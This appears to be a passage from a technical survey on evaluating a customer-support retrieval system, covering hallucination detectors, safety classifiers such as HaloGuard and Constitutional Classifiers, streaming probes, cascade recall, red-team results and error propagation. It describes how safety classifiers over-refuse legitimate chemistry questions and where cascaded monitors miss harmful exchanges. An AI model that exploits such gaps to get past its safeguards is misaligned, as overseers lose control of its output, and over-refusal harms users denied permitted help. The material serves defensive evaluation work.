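Ridder and colleagues ran a more informative test by asking questions with and without a passage. RAGognizer's AUROC was 96% when the passage agreed with what the model had presumably learned in training and 94% when the passage contradicted it. Without a passage, when the detector had to judge answers from memory, its AUROC was 69%, and the best detector reached 72%. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* and *CHORD* also found that probes rarely work well on the activations of a model they were not trained on. Activations therefore contain useful information about support and uncertainty, but there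 is little evidence that they contain a general signal of falsehood. A stronger test would keep the prompt fixed and compare right and wrong answers that the model gives with equal confidence.

### Checking agreement between repeated answers

Some methods detect hallucinations without labelled examples by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, then computes the entropy over the groups. If three of five answers give a refund period of 30 days, one gives 14 and one gives 60, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if they all differed.

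In tests by Ridder and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average answer-level AUROC of 0.65 over four datasets. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether the repeated answers contradict the original, had 0.72, and RAGognizer had 0.86. The results also depend on the generating model. Fonseca and colleagues found that one agreement method had an AUROC of 0.87 on the small model OLMoE and 0.48, about chance, on Gemma. Methods that generated five extra answers per question took five to six times as long as ordinary generation.

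Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are true, because the model can make the same mistake every time. Checking for agreement is still a reasonable start for a company without labels, though it should still collect a few hundred to set the threshold. When answers are based on source passages, a ready-made claim-level classifier is usually better because it checks each claim against those passages.

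### What to do with a flag

Removing the sentence works when the rest of the reply is still correct without it. The system can remove the promise of five working days, for example. But removing "only if you cancelled within 30 days" would make a correct reply wrong, so the system should run the check again on the shortened text.

Retrying can help when the passages contain the answer. Suppose 20% of the assistant's drafts are unsupported, and the detector accepts 89% of sound drafts and catches 67% of unsupported ones. Of every 100 drafts, about 71 sound ones and 7 unsupported ones pass, so 8.5% of the accepted replies are unsupported. Retrying until a draft passes leaves that figure at 8.5%, because the same detector checks each new draft with the same error rates. If the passages lack the answer, a retry mostly produces another made-up answer, and the assistant should say that it could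 not find the information. One or two retries are enough before the system tries something else.

A warning is appropriate for statements that are useful but unconfirmed, such as "Our help pages do not give a payment date." It should identify the doubtful statement, since customers will soon ignore a general notice under every reply. Hobbs and Hinson similarly argue that reviewers lose time on false alarms and learn to disregard the checker.

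A person should review any reply that commits the company to a payment before the customer sees it, with the flagged words marked and the closest passage beside them. If only one flag in four is correct, a reviewer would read about four flagged sentences for each real error. That is manageable for refunds but not for every greeting and explanation, so the system should send a person only the kinds of statement that could cost the company money.

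## Detecting toxic and dangerous text

Unlike a hallucination detector, which can compare an answer with its sources, a safety classifier relies only on a policy, a set of written rules about which texts count as unsafe. Annotators or language models apply the policy to produce the labels, so two classifiers based on different policies can disagree about a text and each be correct under its own policy.

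### Writing the policy

Toxic text attacks or demeans people, while dangerous text helps someone do harm. The annotation form in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) defines a comment as toxic if it contains profanity, insults, threats, a personal attack or negativity about a person's identity. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers dangerous text. Its classifier gives a plain insult a score near zero, because an insult isn't a request for anything harmful. The classifier would therefore be of little use to a support company that wants to detect abusive messages.

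A policy also has to list what is allowed. A customer of an accounting program who asks how employees hide fake invoices could be a thief or an auditor. If the policy covers only the thief, the classifier will probably learn to flag every question on the topic.

A classifier that does well under one policy can miss nearly all unsafe requests under another. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote test requests in 13 language settings from rules in regional AI regulations, and phrased the unsafe ones as routine professional enquiries. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open safety classifier, had an F1 of 0.85 on a general multilingual test but caught only 4% of these requests. Nine of the 11 existing classifiers caught 21% or fewer. The best, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, caught 72% with almost no false alarms, but only this classifier received the relevant rule with each request, so its result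 reflects both the rule and the quality of the model.

Some apparent errors on public tests reflect disagreements about policy. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's errors and blamed the test's label for 77% of the apparent misses, but only 3% of the false alarms. One test had labelled a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. The developers judged the errors under their own policy, which probably favours their classifier. In a later review of 3,107 errors, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) attributes 67% to the model, 19% to wrong labels and 18% to differences in policy, with some errors counted in two groups.

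### Why annotators disagree

Even with a written definition, people often disagree about toxicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 annotations per item. Adding annotators makes the average rating more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement.

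Some of the disagreement follows annotators' group membership and beliefs. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a text was about with annotators who did not. For texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did. For texts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the rates at which outsiders missed harm and exaggerated it were closer together. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic.

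Datasets usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. If one of five annotators belongs to the targeted group and the other four disagree with them, the label records only the majority's view. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) instead predicts how different groups of annotators would judge a text, which improved predictions on two toxicity datasets. The company still has to decide which group's judgement should block a message.

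Replacing human annotators with language models makes labels more consistent but not necessarily fairer, since the models can share a bias. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models agreed with each other more than the humans did about harmful election posts.

The correct label also depends on context, but annotators often see a comment without the conversation around it. "You're dead" can be banter in a chat about a video game and a threat in a message to a former partner.

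### Unequal false-positive rates

A classifier can learn the biases in its labels and apply them to every message. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data. The classifiers from all five sets tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English than for tweets in Standard American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reduced false positives on African American English, with little loss of accuracy, by training the classifier to rely less on features that reveal the dialect.

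The gap persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, gave texts in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as texts in Standard American English. Average scores don't measure false-positive rates, though, and differences in what the texts say could explain some of the gap.

Recent work has explained the gap more than it has narrowed it. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters for image generators on prompts in several dialects and on prompts altered to a similar degree by random typing errors. Some dialects changed the filters' results substantially, but the typing errors barely did. Indian English also had almost no effect, even though it departs from standard grammar. Unfamiliar spelling or grammar therefore can't explain the gap, and the filters seem to associate particular dialects with toxicity.

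The same bias can affect other components. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that toxicity filters remove African American English from training data and that reward models are about 4% less accurate on it.

An overall error rate, like a retriever's average recall, can hide a higher error rate for a small group. If 5% of customers write in a dialect and the classifier's false-positive rate is 4% for them and 2% for everyone else, the overall rate is 2.1%. A company needs about 1,000 harmless messages from each group to distinguish 2% from 4% reliably.

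### Open safety classifiers

HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, checks prompts before the language model answers. Its policy has 29 harmful areas and 17 harmless ones, split into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote unsafe requests and harmless ones with the same vocabulary. For instance, an arsonist and a fire investigator might both ask about accelerants, so the classifier has to learn to tell their purposes apart. Harmless requests close to a harmful topic make up 48% of the 1.26 million training prompts.

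The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, that Lenin and colleagues compiled for some open classifiers. A dash means that the model does not perform the task.

| Classifier | Weights | English prompts | English answers | Prompts, 17 languages | Answers, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 68.9 | 62.1 | 53.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 72.9 | 87.1 | 74.1 |
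| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 88.1 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | – | 88.0 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (separate English and multilingual versions) | 0.8 billion | – | 83.6 | – | 83.1 |

The figures come from several papers with slightly different test samples, so gaps of a point or two mean little. HaloGuard would probably score lower on new traffic. The synthetic prompts for version 1.0 imitated the style of several benchmarks' training portions, including those of ToxicChat and WildGuard, where the classifier later had its largest leads. For version 2.0, the developers created corrective training data based on the kinds of mistakes an earlier version made on the six English test sets.

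Results also vary greatly by language. In the developers' multilingual test, the 0.8-billion-weight version of HaloGuard 1.0 wrongly flagged 16% of safe prompts in European languages and Hebrew, 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger version still wrongly flagged 61% in Indic languages and 53% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute this to a shortage of harmful training examples in those languages, but their table shows that harmful examples made up a smaller share of the European data, so the cause remains unclear.

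The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, which checks answers for harm, learned a different shortcut. In 98% of the unsafe training answers, the harm began with the first word, so the classifier could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested it on prompts that each had one safe and one unsafe answer, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. They then trained a copy on new pairs, in which about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly, and averaged the two models' weights. This raised F1 on English answers from 72.8 to 83.6, but the classifier still missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

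### From a written policy to a classifier

HaloGuard's design follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a written policy that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, buying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, and explaining school chemistry is on the harmless one. The training has four steps:

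1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each item on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise carry the wrong label.
3. Software and language models translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless text and fine-tune one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

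When a new threat appears, the developers can change the policy and generate new examples without waiting for people to label real cases. Adding examples from the harmless list made the classifiers more than 40% better at stopping attacks, with the limits on false alarms held fixed.

The January 2025 version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded one.

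### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

A system that shows users an answer as the model writes it has to detect harm before the answer is complete. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system for this, which Anthropic tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. As Claude writes, a probe computes a score at every token from Claude's own activations.
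2. A moving average smooths the scores.
3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which reads the answer so far together with the prompt.
4. The system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system stops the answer.

Judging an answer together with its prompt is useful because a sentence such as "Heat it for another hour" is harmless in a recipe but may be harmful in another context. Replacing separate prompt and answer classifiers with one such "exchange classifier" increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%, so the team looked for ways to reduce it.

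The probe applies a linear formula to the activations from all of Claude's layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a similar probe for a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-weight classifier needs about eight billion.

During training, smoothing averages the raw scores *z* over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

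If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4, so one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the scores jump from −2 to 4 when harm begins, the average passes zero only at the sixth harmful token. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average, which stores only one number.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, which causes a problem for streaming. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss applies the label "harmful" to every token of one and "harmless" to every token of the other. The best the probe can do on the introduction is a probability of 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. The softmax-weighted loss gives each position a weight that depends on its score:

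$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

Here *ℓ* is the cross-entropy, *y* is the label of the exchange and τ is a temperature, which the team set to 1. Four positions with smoothed scores of −3, −2, 2 and 4 would get weights of 0.001, 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88.

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
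|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.33 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | 1.58 | 3.78 |

When the probe's scores start low and end high, the weighted loss barely penalises the low early scores if the exchange is harmful, because the probe has detected the harm by the end. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is large because the high final score would have stopped a good answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

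HaloGuard 2.0 solves the same problem with more detailed labels. Its corrective training data mark the exact point where each answer becomes harmful, and every earlier token has the label "safe". The developers know this point because they generated the safe and harmful parts separately. In real conversations, someone would have to find it.

### The cost and recall of a cascade

Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of running each stage on an exchange, and *e* the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The average cost is

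$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces that fraction to about 0.055. The formula therefore predicts that the cascade needs about one-eighth as much compute with the probe, which matches the figures in the table below.

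A harmful exchange has to get past both stages to be flagged, so recall is

$$R = r_1 \times r_{2|1}$$

where *r*₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and *r*₂|₁ is the share of those that the second stage flags. Suppose the first stage escalates 90% and the second would flag 95% if it saw everything. If the first stage's misses include everything the second would miss, recall is 90%. If the two miss entirely different exchanges, it is 85%. The second stage can't recover what the first lets through, so the first threshold should be low enough to escalate many harmless exchanges.

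The new system scored real traffic in the background for a month and ultimately flagged 0.05% of it, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A "high-risk" attack is one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
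| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row is a new implementation of the 2025 design, so its 0.073% can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.38%. The cost column shows cost relative to that row, not to the cost of running Claude. If the first system added about 24% to Claude's cost, as the 2025 version did, the newest system adds less than 1%.

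### Why averaging a probe with a classifier helps

As with ensembles of reward models, averaging two scores removes only the errors that they don't share. If both have errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the average has error variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Averaging two scores reduces the variance by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 25% when it is 0.5. Two separate classifiers tend to make similar mistakes because both learn from the text of the exchange. The probe reads the activations of the model writing the answer, and these may contain different information.

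Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and used less compute. They chose the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but this probably matters little because equal weights worked almost as well.

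### What red-team tests can establish

In a red-team test, people try to get past the safeguards, usually for a reward. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system, with prizes of up to $35,000. Nobody found a single method that produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is good evidence that people with similar skills, time and incentives would find the system hard to defeat. It doesn't prove that no such method exists, and attackers got past earlier versions.

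The counts are also too small to rank the systems. If the newest system were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

A test result applies only to the system that people attacked. The 2025 red-team test lasted more than 3,000 hours, but it used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The version that added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals had automated tests instead. The grading is also uncertain because a language model scored how much detail each answer contained. Sharma and colleagues found that this grading sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from information that would help someone cause harm.

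### The cost to legitimate users

A rate of 0.05% means 500 stopped exchanges in every million. Some are harmful, but most may be false alarms, as often happens when harmful traffic is rare.

False flags also fall mainly on people who work near the forbidden subject. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in the examination benchmark MMLU, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. If each flag were independent, a chemist who asked ten questions of that kind would have a 95% chance of at least one block. In 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. (Content filters caused similar trouble in Gruber's reranker tests, where they blocked harmless search queries.)

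Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the mistakes are partly due to limited ability in chemistry. Switching to probes may make the problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all had the same refusal rate on general conversations.

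At the accounting company, auditors and fraud investigators are the users most at risk of being wrongly flagged. The company should collect a few hundred of their real questions and measure false flags on those separately. It can also send their flagged messages to a person instead of refusing them automatically.

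## How errors pass from one component to the next

A component can do well on its own test set and still add little to the finished system, because in use it works on the output of other components, including their mistakes. Those mistakes do less damage if a later component can catch them.

### One chain in numbers

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers each ask the support assistant a question that one help passage answers. The retriever finds that passage for 90% of the questions, and the reranker keeps it in the prompt for 85% of those. The generating model answers correctly 92% of the time when it has the passage and 15% of the time when it doesn't.

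The passage reaches the prompt for 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of questions, so the share of correct answers is

$$0.765 \times 0.92 + 0.235 \times 0.15 = 0.739$$

A hallucination detector then checks the answers, and the system withholds any it flags. The detector has 80% recall and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If it catches all kinds of error equally well, it lets through 52 of the 261 wrong answers and 702 of the 739 correct ones, so about 6.9% of the answers customers see are wrong.

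That condition matters because in 200 of the 261 wrong answers, the right passage never reached the prompt, and many of these answers will repeat what some other passage says. If the prompt contains only the monthly-plan passage and the assistant tells an annual customer that no refund is due, the prompt fully supports the answer. A detector that compares answers with passages will usually accept it. Suppose the detector catches only 20% of the errors made without the right passage but still catches 80% of the others.

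| | All answers | Shown, if errors are equally easy to catch | Shown, if the detector catches 20% of errors made without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 739 | 702 | 702 |
| Wrong, with the right passage | 61 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong, without it | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong share of answers shown | | 6.9% | 19.7% |

A better detector of the same kind would barely help, because even if it caught all 61 errors made with the right passage, 18.5% of the answers shown would still be wrong.

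Tests of single components miss this problem. A dataset such as RAGTruth labels an answer by whether it agrees with the supplied source, so a detector is scored as correct when it passes an answer that is faithful to the wrong passage. The generating model's 92% comes from a test that always supplies the right passage. Detecting the problem requires running real questions through the whole chain and comparing the final answers with correct ones.

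### What a wrong passage does to the answer

When a model doesn't get the right passage, its accuracy depends on what it gets instead. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, wrote 959 multiple-choice questions with three short passages each. The first passage gives the right answer. The second states a true fact about a different year, place or entity. The third falsely gives the answer from the second passage as the answer to the question. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions, and the table covers only those that a model got right with no passage.

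| Passages in the prompt | Model switches to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True but about something else | 29.3% |
| The same, plus the right passage | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% |
| The same, plus the right passage | 21.0% |

The monthly-plan passage is true but about something else, so adding the annual-plan passage to the prompt should remove nearly all the harm. A page that still states last year's refund rule is more like the false passage. In that case order matters a lot, because the models switched answers in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first and in 3.9% when the right one did. These models already knew the answers, but a model can't know a company's own rules that way, so a wrong passage by itself would probably do more damage in customer support.

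Instructing the models to use only passages that apply, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved the errors from true but irrelevant facts, mainly because the models abstained much more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together.

Other studies find similar effects. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory but 42.0% after reading misleading passages. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAG-Stress* that ordinary accuracy hides this effect, because it does not separate answers that a passage made wrong from answers the model would have got wrong anyway.

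### Replacing one component at a time

A company can find the component worth fixing by replacing each component's output in turn with perfect output and rerunning everything after it. To simulate a perfect retriever, it adds the right passage to the candidates whenever the passage is missing. To simulate a perfect reranker, it puts the right passage in the prompt whenever the retriever found it. The last column below uses the detector that catches only 20% of errors made without the passage.

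| What is perfect | Correct answers | Wrong share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.9% | 19.7% |
| Retriever | 80.5% | 13.1% |
| Reranker | 84.3% | 9.3% |
| Generating model, when it has the passage | 80.0% | 17.4% |
| Retriever and reranker | 92.0% | 1.8% |

The reranker is the first component to improve because it loses 135 right passages. The retriever misses 100, and the reranker would drop 15 of those even if the retriever found them. Perfecting the retriever would produce almost the same number of correct answers as perfecting the generating model, but improving the retriever is more useful here because the detector already catches most of the generating model's own errors.

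Testing with perfect output shows the most a repair could achieve, and real repairs achieve less. If the test always puts the right passage first, the result will look better than any real reranker could achieve, as the order effect in *MisleadQA* suggests.

Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential Question Answering*, ran replacement tests on a deliberately hard task in which the passages contain only clues to the answer. A passage might describe an Argentine footballer who played for Barcelona without naming Lionel Messi. When the small model Gemma 3 4B wrote the answers, 15.3% were correct with the best real retriever and reranker, 50.4% with a perfect retriever and a real reranker, and 90.2% with perfect output from both.

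The retriever is clearly the first component to fix, but the remaining 40-point gap overstates how much of the error comes from the reranker. For the top figure, a question counted as answered if any one of its relevant passages led to the right answer. This allowed as many as 325 attempts at a question, whereas an ordinary system gets one.

### When a better component does not give better answers

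In the same experiments, fine-tuning an older retriever, DPR, raised the share of questions with a relevant passage in the top five from 21.2% to 28.1%, but the share answered correctly fell from 9.4% to 8.2%. Mozafari and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned retriever found more relevant passages but ordered them badly. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned retriever with a reranker led to slightly more correct answers than the original with a reranker (12.5% versus 11.8%).

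Fine-tuning the reranker, MonoT5, slightly raised the share of correct answers with a perfect retriever (from 50.4% to 51.1%) and lowered it with a real one (from 15.3% to 13.9%). These differences are small, but they are a reason to test a reranker on the candidates it will actually receive.

More retrieved text can also make it harder for the generating model to answer correctly. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieval quality and answer quality did not consistently rise together. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.1% of questions correctly when the right passage came with ordinary search results, and 47.9% when it came with passages selected or written to distract.

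Results for search agents, which run many searches before answering, are more encouraging. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) tested OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 830 hard research questions. For each search, the model reranked the top 10, 20 or 50 results and read the best five. The table gives percentages at the highest reasoning effort. Recall is the share of the necessary documents that the agent found.

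| Results reranked per search | Recall, 20b | Correct, 20b | Recall, 120b | Correct, 120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 41.4 | 61.4 | 51.2 |
| 10 | 63.4 | 48.3 | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 68.8 | 52.7 | 68.6 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 71.3 | 56.0 | 74.9 | 63.4 |

Better retrieval led to better answers at every step, and the smaller model with deep reranking beat the larger one without reranking. With 20 results, the two agents found the same share of the documents, but the larger agent's accuracy was six points higher because the smaller one made worse use of what it found.

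The larger agent also did better with reranking than with more reasoning, and took less time. At medium effort with 50 results reranked, it answered 58.0% of questions correctly and took 60 seconds per question, compared with 51.2% and 185 seconds at high effort without reranking.

Small gains in recall sometimes did not improve the answers. At medium effort, the 20b agent reranked 20 results either with itself or with a 0.6-billion-weight cross-encoder. Its own reranking gave three points more recall, but almost the same share of answers was correct (43.4% and 43.1%). With 50 results, the agent's own reranking led by six points in recall and 4.4 points in correct answers. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin ran each configuration only once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

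A reranker can't recover documents that the retriever didn't return. Using each original question as a single search and reranking the top ten results gave a recall@10 of 20.8% with every reranker, because reordering those results doesn't change which documents are in the top ten. Reranking the top 50 raised recall@10 to as much as 34.4%.

### Logging every stage

A replacement test depends on finding where the right passage was lost. For each request, the system should therefore store the question and answer, the retriever's candidates and their scores, the passages in the prompt, the draft, the detector's scores, the final action and the version of every component. With the right passages labelled for a test set, a simple rule can assign each wrong answer to a stage. If the passage is missing from the candidates, the retriever failed to find it. If it is among the candidates but missing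 from the prompt, the reranker dropped it. Otherwise, the generating model received the passage, so the error arose after reranking.

In the worked chain, this rule assigns 85 errors to the retriever, 115 to the reranker and 61 to the generating model. Perfecting the retriever would remove only about 65 errors, because later components would still fail on some of the questions it fixed. These counts are a quick guide to where to look, but the replacement test gives a better estimate of how many errors a repair would remove.

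*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind, with an extra stage for splitting documents into passages. The rule's choice of stage matched the human annotators' choice for only 57.8% of 377 errors. The rule attributed 122 errors to the generating model, while the annotators, who looked for the earliest fault, attributed 93 to it.

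Though rough, the labels helped the team find useful repairs. The team cut documents at sentence boundaries and sent more passages to the generating model, which raised the share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors that the rule attributed to earlier stages fell from 560 to 246, while those attributed to the generating model rose slightly, from 272 to 288. The team made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

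A correct answer can also hide a fault. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, examined 1,500 runs of five open-source RAG systems. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, but 202 of these still produced a correct answer, for example because the generating model had learned the answer in training. That training won't help with a question about the company's own refund rule. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% involved a fault in a stage before the generating model.

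The RAGLog tool looks for faulty stages using only the logs, without reference answers. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.58 and 0.52 for two general coding agents. Each run costs half a cent, so checking 20,000 exchanges a week would cost $100. However, language models labelled both the training and test data, so an error they share with RAGLog's checks would not show up in its score.

Agents are harder to diagnose because they react to a fault by changing their later searches. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps and let the agent continue. When documents were missing or misleading at the second or third step, repairing one step at a time identified the right step in only 25% to 48% of failures, even with the reference answer available. One simpler method was 91% accurate on first-step faults, but only because it nearly always chose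 the first step.

Engineers can use logs to trace individual failures and a fixed end-to-end test set to tell whether a change helped overall. Suppose the company has 400 questions with checked answers and replaces its reranker. The new version corrects 30 wrong answers but gets 14 wrong that were right before, a gain of four percentage points. If the change made no real difference, the 44 changed answers would split about evenly, and a gap of 16 or more in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. If each version were instead tested on a fresh sample of 400 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points, so a four-point gain would be indistinguishable from chance. The checked answers need updating whenever the help pages change.

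### Errors that travel through training data

Components also pass on errors before a system is in use, when one model labels or selects another's training data. Choi and colleagues used a language model to relabel search passages for training a retriever. The smaller version of the model made the retriever worse, and the larger version made it better. Agreement with human labels would have given little warning of this, since Cohen's kappa was 0.31 for the small model and 0.37 for the large one. But the small model relabelled about twice as many passages and discarded 39%, compared with 22% for the large one. A company should therefore check how many labels a model changes, and train a small retriever on the result before relabelling everything.

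A model trained on another model's labels can learn that model's weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) cites evidence that copying the query into an irrelevant passage often leads a language model to label the passage highly relevant. A reranker trained on such labels could learn to favour pages stuffed with likely questions.

A retriever can learn an unintended preference from its training data, even when people wrote the labels. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on pairs of passages with the same meaning, one written by a person and one by a language model. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels ranked the machine-written versions higher on average on all 14 datasets, although not every difference was significant. Three others showed no consistent preference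 at first, but fine-tuning on MS MARCO moved all three towards machine-written text.

The retrievers' preference for machine-written text may come partly from their training data, where relevant passages tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest, as machine-written text also tends to be. Predictability can be only part of the explanation, because its correlation with the retrievers' scores was positive but tiny (0.02 to 0.03). If a support company publishes its assistant's replies as help articles, the retriever may favour them over the original documentation, and the assistant may then repeat their mistakes and cite the articles as support. Choosing training negatives that resemble the positives in style reduced the preference, as did removing one direction from the finished embeddings. Labelling machine-written pages and ranking the approved original first would be simpler.

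Reward models pass on errors when they select the answers a language model trains on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes several methods that filter training text this way. Suppose half of the candidate answers are long and half short, all equally good, and the reward model is 1.5 times as likely to keep a long one. The filtered set is then 60% long. If each new model writes long answers at the same rate as the filtered set it trained on, the same filter raises the share to 69% in the second round and 77% in the third. This is a slower form of over-optimisation that can occur without reinforcement learning.

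*From Constitutions to Control* tested this route by changing only the reward model that selected the answers, while keeping the prompts and training settings fixed. Policies trained with the penalised reward model were less sycophantic, and the difference therefore came through the selection. Some biases start earlier, in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked words about agency and communion (roughly, achievement and fellowship) differently. More preference data reduced the difference, but one pair of models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 preferences.

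Such biases can be only partly removed later. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) linked several of them to the training data of widely used reward models, and extra training on counterexamples reduced them modestly. Fein and colleagues also warn that a reward model that favors its own base model's style may score a related policy too highly. People should therefore judge samples of both what the filter keeps and what it rejects, and compare them for length, tone and accuracy.

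### Feedback only on the answers users saw

Customers can rate only the answers that the system shows them, so training data taken from a live system's logs has no customer ratings for withheld answers. In the worked chain, with the detector that misses most errors made without the right passage, customers see 702 correct answers and 172 wrong ones. The system withholds 37 correct answers and 89 wrong ones.

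Suppose the company retrains its detector on the rated answers. Errors made with the right passage are 23% of all errors but only 7% of those in the log, because the old detector removed most of them. The training data therefore contain few examples of the errors that the old detector caught, so the new one may be worse at catching them. The data also contain no evidence about the 37 false alarms, and customers will rate some confident wrong answers as helpful.

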